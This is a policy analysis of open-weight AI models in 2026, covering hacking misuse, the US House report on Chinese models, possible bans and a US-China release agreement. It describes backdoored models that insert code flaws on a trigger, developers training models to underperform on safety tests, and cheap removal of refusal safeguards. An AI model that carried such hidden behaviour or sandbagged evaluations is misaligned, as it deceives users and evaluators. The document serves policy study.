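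According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have set a new record for open models, but the released version did not. Moonshot was in effect judging its release by marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of models already public. The release left that baseline unchanged, but the baseline was already far above K3's level three months earlier, and the next developer to use the same rule can publish a model that scores up to 85.7 per cent.

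The upgrade also makes the joint test of K3 less reassuring. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training after the main run. The British and American institutes had tested K3 as Moonshot released it and found it poor at building attacks. Three months later, the additional training had almost tripled the score on Moonshot's test. Anyone with the K3 weights could in principle have tried this from 27 July, but the training took far more computing than a lone criminal could afford, so mostly governments and large companies could have done it. Testing only the published version gives little indication of what such an organisation could make of it.

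### More attacks since September

Hackers were interested in open models before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released. In June, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. These discussions are evidence of interest in the model, but not of how many attacks it was used in.

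Better evidence came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to CyberScoop, the centre said that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

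This fits the joint test, in which K3 could take over a weakly defended network but usually got stuck. If attackers mostly succeed against organisations that neglect ordinary precautions, those organisations can protect themselves without controls on weights. However, the Firefox attack would have worked even on people who had installed every update. Also, an agency can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and more skilful ones may be harder to notice.

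Figures from the security firm VulnCheck seem less alarming. More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4 per cent. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws grew about as fast as the number recorded, from roughly 700 to 1,400. The figures don't measure how much damage each flaw caused, and one flaw in a popular program can matter more than a hundred in obscure ones.

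### Defenders with the same weights

Open models have also helped defenders. The clearest case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in, partly because the intruder was a closed model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for flaws. The American networking company Cisco has published a set of open-weight models called Antares for the same purpose, according to The Next Web.

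In the largest known defensive effort, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Organisations without early access had to wait, and for many of them an open model was the first strong one they could use freely. The blog post *a year to fix security*, published in September by the programmer jyn, argues that AI can now find and fix flaws fast enough, and that the difficult part is getting the fixes installed.

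Attackers and defenders can therefore use the same file, but with different results. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can choose when to strike, while a defender has to find most of the flaws, check that the fixes don't break anything, and persuade customers to install them. But a defender can study its own source code and start before the product goes on sale. Ament and colleagues, who have some of the best evidence on this, decline to say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

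### What nobody can trace to open weights

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 shortly before the autumn rise in attacks that British officials noticed. The timing doesn't show that the summer's releases caused the rise, because closed models and the tools that let models work unsupervised also improved over the same months. The National Cyber Security Centre mentions both open models and illegally resold access but does not say how many attacks involved each. Even a complete ban on open weights would not have removed the resold access.

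Criminals had also used AI for serious attacks before K3 or GLM-5.3 existed. In May, Google confirmed the first known case in which an AI system found a previously unknown flaw and built an attack that a criminal then used, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*. The article calls the system a frontier model but does not name it. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws also does not show which model attackers used, or whether they used one. Attackers probably learned of some of the flaws because defenders with AI had found and published them.

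The missing evidence does not show that open models are safe either. Developers of closed models can report the hackers they catch, but nobody sees what people do with a downloaded copy, so known cases will tend to involve closed models even if attackers prefer open ones. Nuclear inspectors can compare a stockpile with a government's declaration, but there is no list of who has K3. Some evidence could come from hosting companies' records, or from attackers' own servers when police seize them, since K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights are hard to overlook.

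## Washington and Beijing on Chinese open weights

During the Cold War, American officials used export controls to keep American technology away from rivals. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had much the same aim. By the autumn, though, much of the debate in Washington was about Chinese technology entering the United States. The strongest open-weight models were Chinese, American companies were building products on them, and an American export rule can do little about a file that a company in Beijing has posted online.

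Officials worry that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese developers and that criminals will misuse their models. These problems need different measures, because hackers could still download a Chinese model even if Airbnb stopped using it.

### The House report

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the inquiry began in April and also considered whether companies had any choice besides expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

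Three companies gave the committees documents and briefings. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use such models.

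The chairmen reached five findings, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports with some of the evidence:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the main hosting site over the previous year.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the frontier. The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
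3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from distilling American models, and American firms also sell them training data, reportedly worth about $500 million a year.
4. The Chinese government supports open release as a way to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and the developers have begun to make money from it.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

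There is good evidence that the companies use these models, but it doesn't show how much they depend on them. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives the same download figure and cautions that downloads alone do not mean products or revenue. DoorDash counted any model family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months. Anysphere is the clearest case of dependence, because it built its flagship model on a Chinese one.

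The finding on distillation goes further than the public evidence. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. This supports the claim that the companies copied, but doesn't show that copying explains much of their progress, and Nathan Lambert doubts that it does. The chairmen's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

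They write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. Their main example is GLM-5.3, because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was only about five months older. But Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which suggests that the lag had changed little. It is more doubtful that a six-month lag is safe. According to the committees, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

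The chairmen's most striking example of harm comes from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks within days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking program that used a DeepSeek model. This links a particular Chinese model to serious attacks, unlike the British figures on the autumn's hacking. It would be weaker evidence about open weights if the attacker used DeepSeek's paid service, which the company can monitor, rather than a downloaded copy.

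The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support under these restrictions.

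### Huawei and the downloaded file

In their foreword, the chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone networks. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid to "rip and replace" it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion and had to add another $3 billion when approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. The work is still unfinished after six years.

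A company that has downloaded a model can run it without contacting its maker, whereas a telephone carrier needs its supplier for spare parts and software updates. The weights cannot send anything to China by themselves. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk to users' data. A Chinese developer also cannot switch off a downloaded copy the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

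However, a model can have hidden behaviour. A developer could train one to write sound code usually but to insert a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain organisation. Testers who never mentioned that organisation would see nothing wrong, and nobody can reliably find such behaviour by examining the weights. The danger is greater if a company lets the model act as an agent with access to email or the internet, because then it can send data out.

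There is some evidence that Chinese models behave oddly, but not that they have been sabotaged. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Training a model to avoid a subject may accidentally make its other work worse when that subject comes up. In 2025 CAISI found a more ordinary weakness: agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. Either fault could harm users, whatever the developer intended.

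Fears about backdoors in Huawei's equipment are also unproven. Sharma points out that there is no publicly confirmed case of a government using one to spy. Sharma argues that China gained power because other countries came to depend on Huawei and could not easily stop using its equipment. The Huawei comparison therefore fits the business that Chinese companies are building around the weights file, but not the file itself.

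Ethiopia shows how such dependence can develop. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national telephone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government had to divide the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. With AI, the model is free and the supplier earns money from related services. Alibaba gives away Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud service, and Huawei has launched a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Customers who want the next model also depend on its developer choosing to publish it.

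So far, this dependence is mostly a prediction. Sharma accepts that a ministry that can move to an American model within a few months is not yet dependent, and that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. In Southeast Asia, developers of the main regional models have deliberately built on both American and Chinese ones. The chairmen are right that a renamed, altered model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, but DoorDash's experience suggests that a model, once found, is usually much cheaper to replace.

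### Purchasing rules and labels

American officials have acted mainly by restricting what the government buys. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models. The Department of Homeland Security gave federal civilian agencies a similar order in October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek.

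Two proposals in Congress would go further. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a House bill from 1 October that would stop federal agencies from buying software built on models from "foreign entities of concern". The Senate's draft defence bill names ten Chinese companies and would also keep the Pentagon from using models "substantially derived" from theirs, including by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging with other models.

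The rule is difficult to apply because it is hard to know where a model came from. People have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen alone, and the British institute lists tracing an altered copy to its original as an unsolved problem. A contractor might break the rule unknowingly if its supplier bought a product from someone else who had used Qwen. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would help if suppliers reported them honestly.

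The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, though its level of support was unclear. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and uses Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

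A disclosure rule would have required Cursor to tell its customers which model Composer 2 was built on, but not whether that model was safe. Some companies might switch to a worse model to avoid embarrassment. The rule would have no effect on criminals, who wouldn't disclose which models they use.

### Could the United States ban them?

*Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers, Sharma and Jennifer Tridgell, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The government could order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files, forbid American companies from hosting the models, or punish people for using them. Large businesses would probably obey. A determined user could still get a copy from a foreign site or directly from another user, as people did with Mistral's model in 2023.

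Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, given the constitutional limits on restricting publications. The administration had reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability could have some effect on a model as large as K3, but foreign hosts could take over some of the business.

Officials have also threatened the developers. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to those on it. Three months later, according to Zhou, it had not listed any for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, under its other name, Zhipu, when it published GLM-5.3. Listing can make it harder for a company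 to buy chips for its next model, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes an economic case against banning Chinese open-weight models. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and, it argues, raise prices. It also argues that bans invite retaliation and make American companies less eager to innovate. The comparison works for businesses that want cheap models, but it does little to address misuse, such as a stranger using a model to hack a bank, because imported cars pose no similar risk.

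### American alternatives

Another response is to offer companies better models than the Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In early October Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, published its first open-weight model, Beam. It has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them to process each word fragment. Nvidia has a reason to help, because every company that runs its own model needs chips.

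On 1 December Amazon released Ergo and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. It passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, and Raschka estimated that Ergo was almost three months further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro. Ergo may still be good enough for a company like Airbnb, which mainly needs a model to answer customers and summarise calls, and using an American model would save it some trouble in Washington.

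This would reduce dependence on China but not misuse. Hackers can remove the safeguards from American open models too, and if American developers overtook Chinese ones, more capable models would be freely available. Just Security argues, however, that restricting American releases would turn developers in other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China. Both points can be true, and together they make it hard for Washington to compete in open models while asking others to hold theirs back.

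### What governments can still control

Khawam argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. After a model's weights are published, a government could still act in several places, though each covers only some of the people who might use the model.

| Where a government could act | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that host models | Keep large models from people who have no server | Private servers and foreign hosts |
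| Chips and cloud computing | Limit retraining and the number of copies someone can run | A single copy that gives advice |
| Access to closed models | Make distillation slower and more expensive | Progress from published research and the developer's own work |
| Government purchasing | Keep a model out of federal systems | Most private businesses |
| The developer's next release | Keep a more capable model from becoming public | Weights already published |

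Hosting companies would have to recognise misuse, and those in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment failed to do so. Closed developers have more direct control over distillation. In October Anthropic reported that new defences had reduced how much of its models' reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou notes that the company called on other American providers to do the same, because copiers would otherwise move to the least protected one.

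Malicious groups are the hardest to reach because they don't bid for government contracts, and a small group may need only one copy of a model. Lopez Conte finds that policy has not kept up with the spread of open-source AI among these groups. The most effective time to stop them is before a model's weights are published, and for the best open models, the decision to publish belongs mostly to Chinese companies and their government.

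### Openness and control in Beijing

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sees the speech as making China's lead in open models explicit state policy. Xi also welcomed an international AI organisation, based in Shanghai, that 29 countries had founded the day before.

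Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people read too much into that line. The Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" dates back to a 2017 government plan, before the current kind of language model existed. Xi next spoke about risk and the need to ensure "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

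The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Publication brings Chinese companies attention, investors and engineers. It also lets customers abroad run the models on their own chips, which helps Chinese companies that are short of chips. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes in *Two Loops* (2026) how wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

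Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to turn against open models over their possible use by dissidents, though Westerners often expect this. People in China have to prove their identity to get online, the state watches the main platforms, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a crackdown. But he was writing in August, before GLM-5.3 and the attacks on South Korean banks, and he relied partly on the joint test that found K3 far behind American models at hacking.

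Chinese companies don't publish the weights of all their models. Alibaba, for example, had kept its flagship Max models closed while giving away smaller Qwen models. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Sharma describes the proposal as covering the companies' most advanced models. Officials could have commercial reasons as well as fears about misuse, since companies earn more from closed models and those models don't help American competitors.

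Such restrictions would worry countries that adopted Chinese models to avoid relying on the United States. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what fewer open releases would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind newer models each month.

Warnings about AI have also grown stronger in China. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't bind the government, but it weakens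 the claim that Chinese officials regard such dangers as an American excuse for holding China back.

### An agreement on what not to publish

Sebastian Mallaby proposes that the United States and China agree to keep dangerous weights closed and offer AI to everyone else. This would work only if both countries gained from it. At present Chinese companies would give up more, because they publish weights to win customers abroad, whereas the leading American companies already sell closed models. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps easier access to chips. Other countries might also doubt a promise of access from Washington after the June order on Fable 5.

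General statements in favour of openness are easier to sign. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, the American government signed one in China while officials in Washington were still debating whether to blacklist Chinese models.

An agreement covering only biological weapons seems more plausible than a broad one. A virus made with a model's help could spread to both countries, and neither government gains much from letting strangers learn how to make one. Hacking is different because both governments use it themselves, and defenders need capable models to find flaws.

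Checking whether the other side had kept its promise would be easier in some ways than nuclear inspection. Inspectors would not have to search for secret laboratories, because each country could keep any model it liked without publishing its weights. But a release is irreversible, so the governments would have to test each advanced model beforehand and agree on what result was too dangerous.

Using the developer's paid service, as the British and American institutes did with K3, would not be enough, because testers would need to retrain a model to see how dangerous others could make it. The developer might give them the weights a few weeks early, and would lose little by doing so if it was about to publish them anyway. But if the model failed the test, a rival government would already have a copy. Testers could avoid this by working on the developer's own servers, if both sides trusted them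 to see everything they needed.

They would also have to trust the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them badly, and questions hard enough to show that a model has dangerous knowledge of biology might be dangerous to share. Even with a good test, a government could let a model leak and blame thieves, or a company in a third country could publish one. An agreement would need some way to investigate such a release, but whoever published the weights could alter them first to make their origin harder to prove.

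The two governments might instead each restrict their own developers for their own reasons. Beijing could do this through the export rules it is considering, without asking Washington to verify anything. But Chinese officials would struggle to keep such rules if American companies began winning customers abroad with better open models, as Congress wants.
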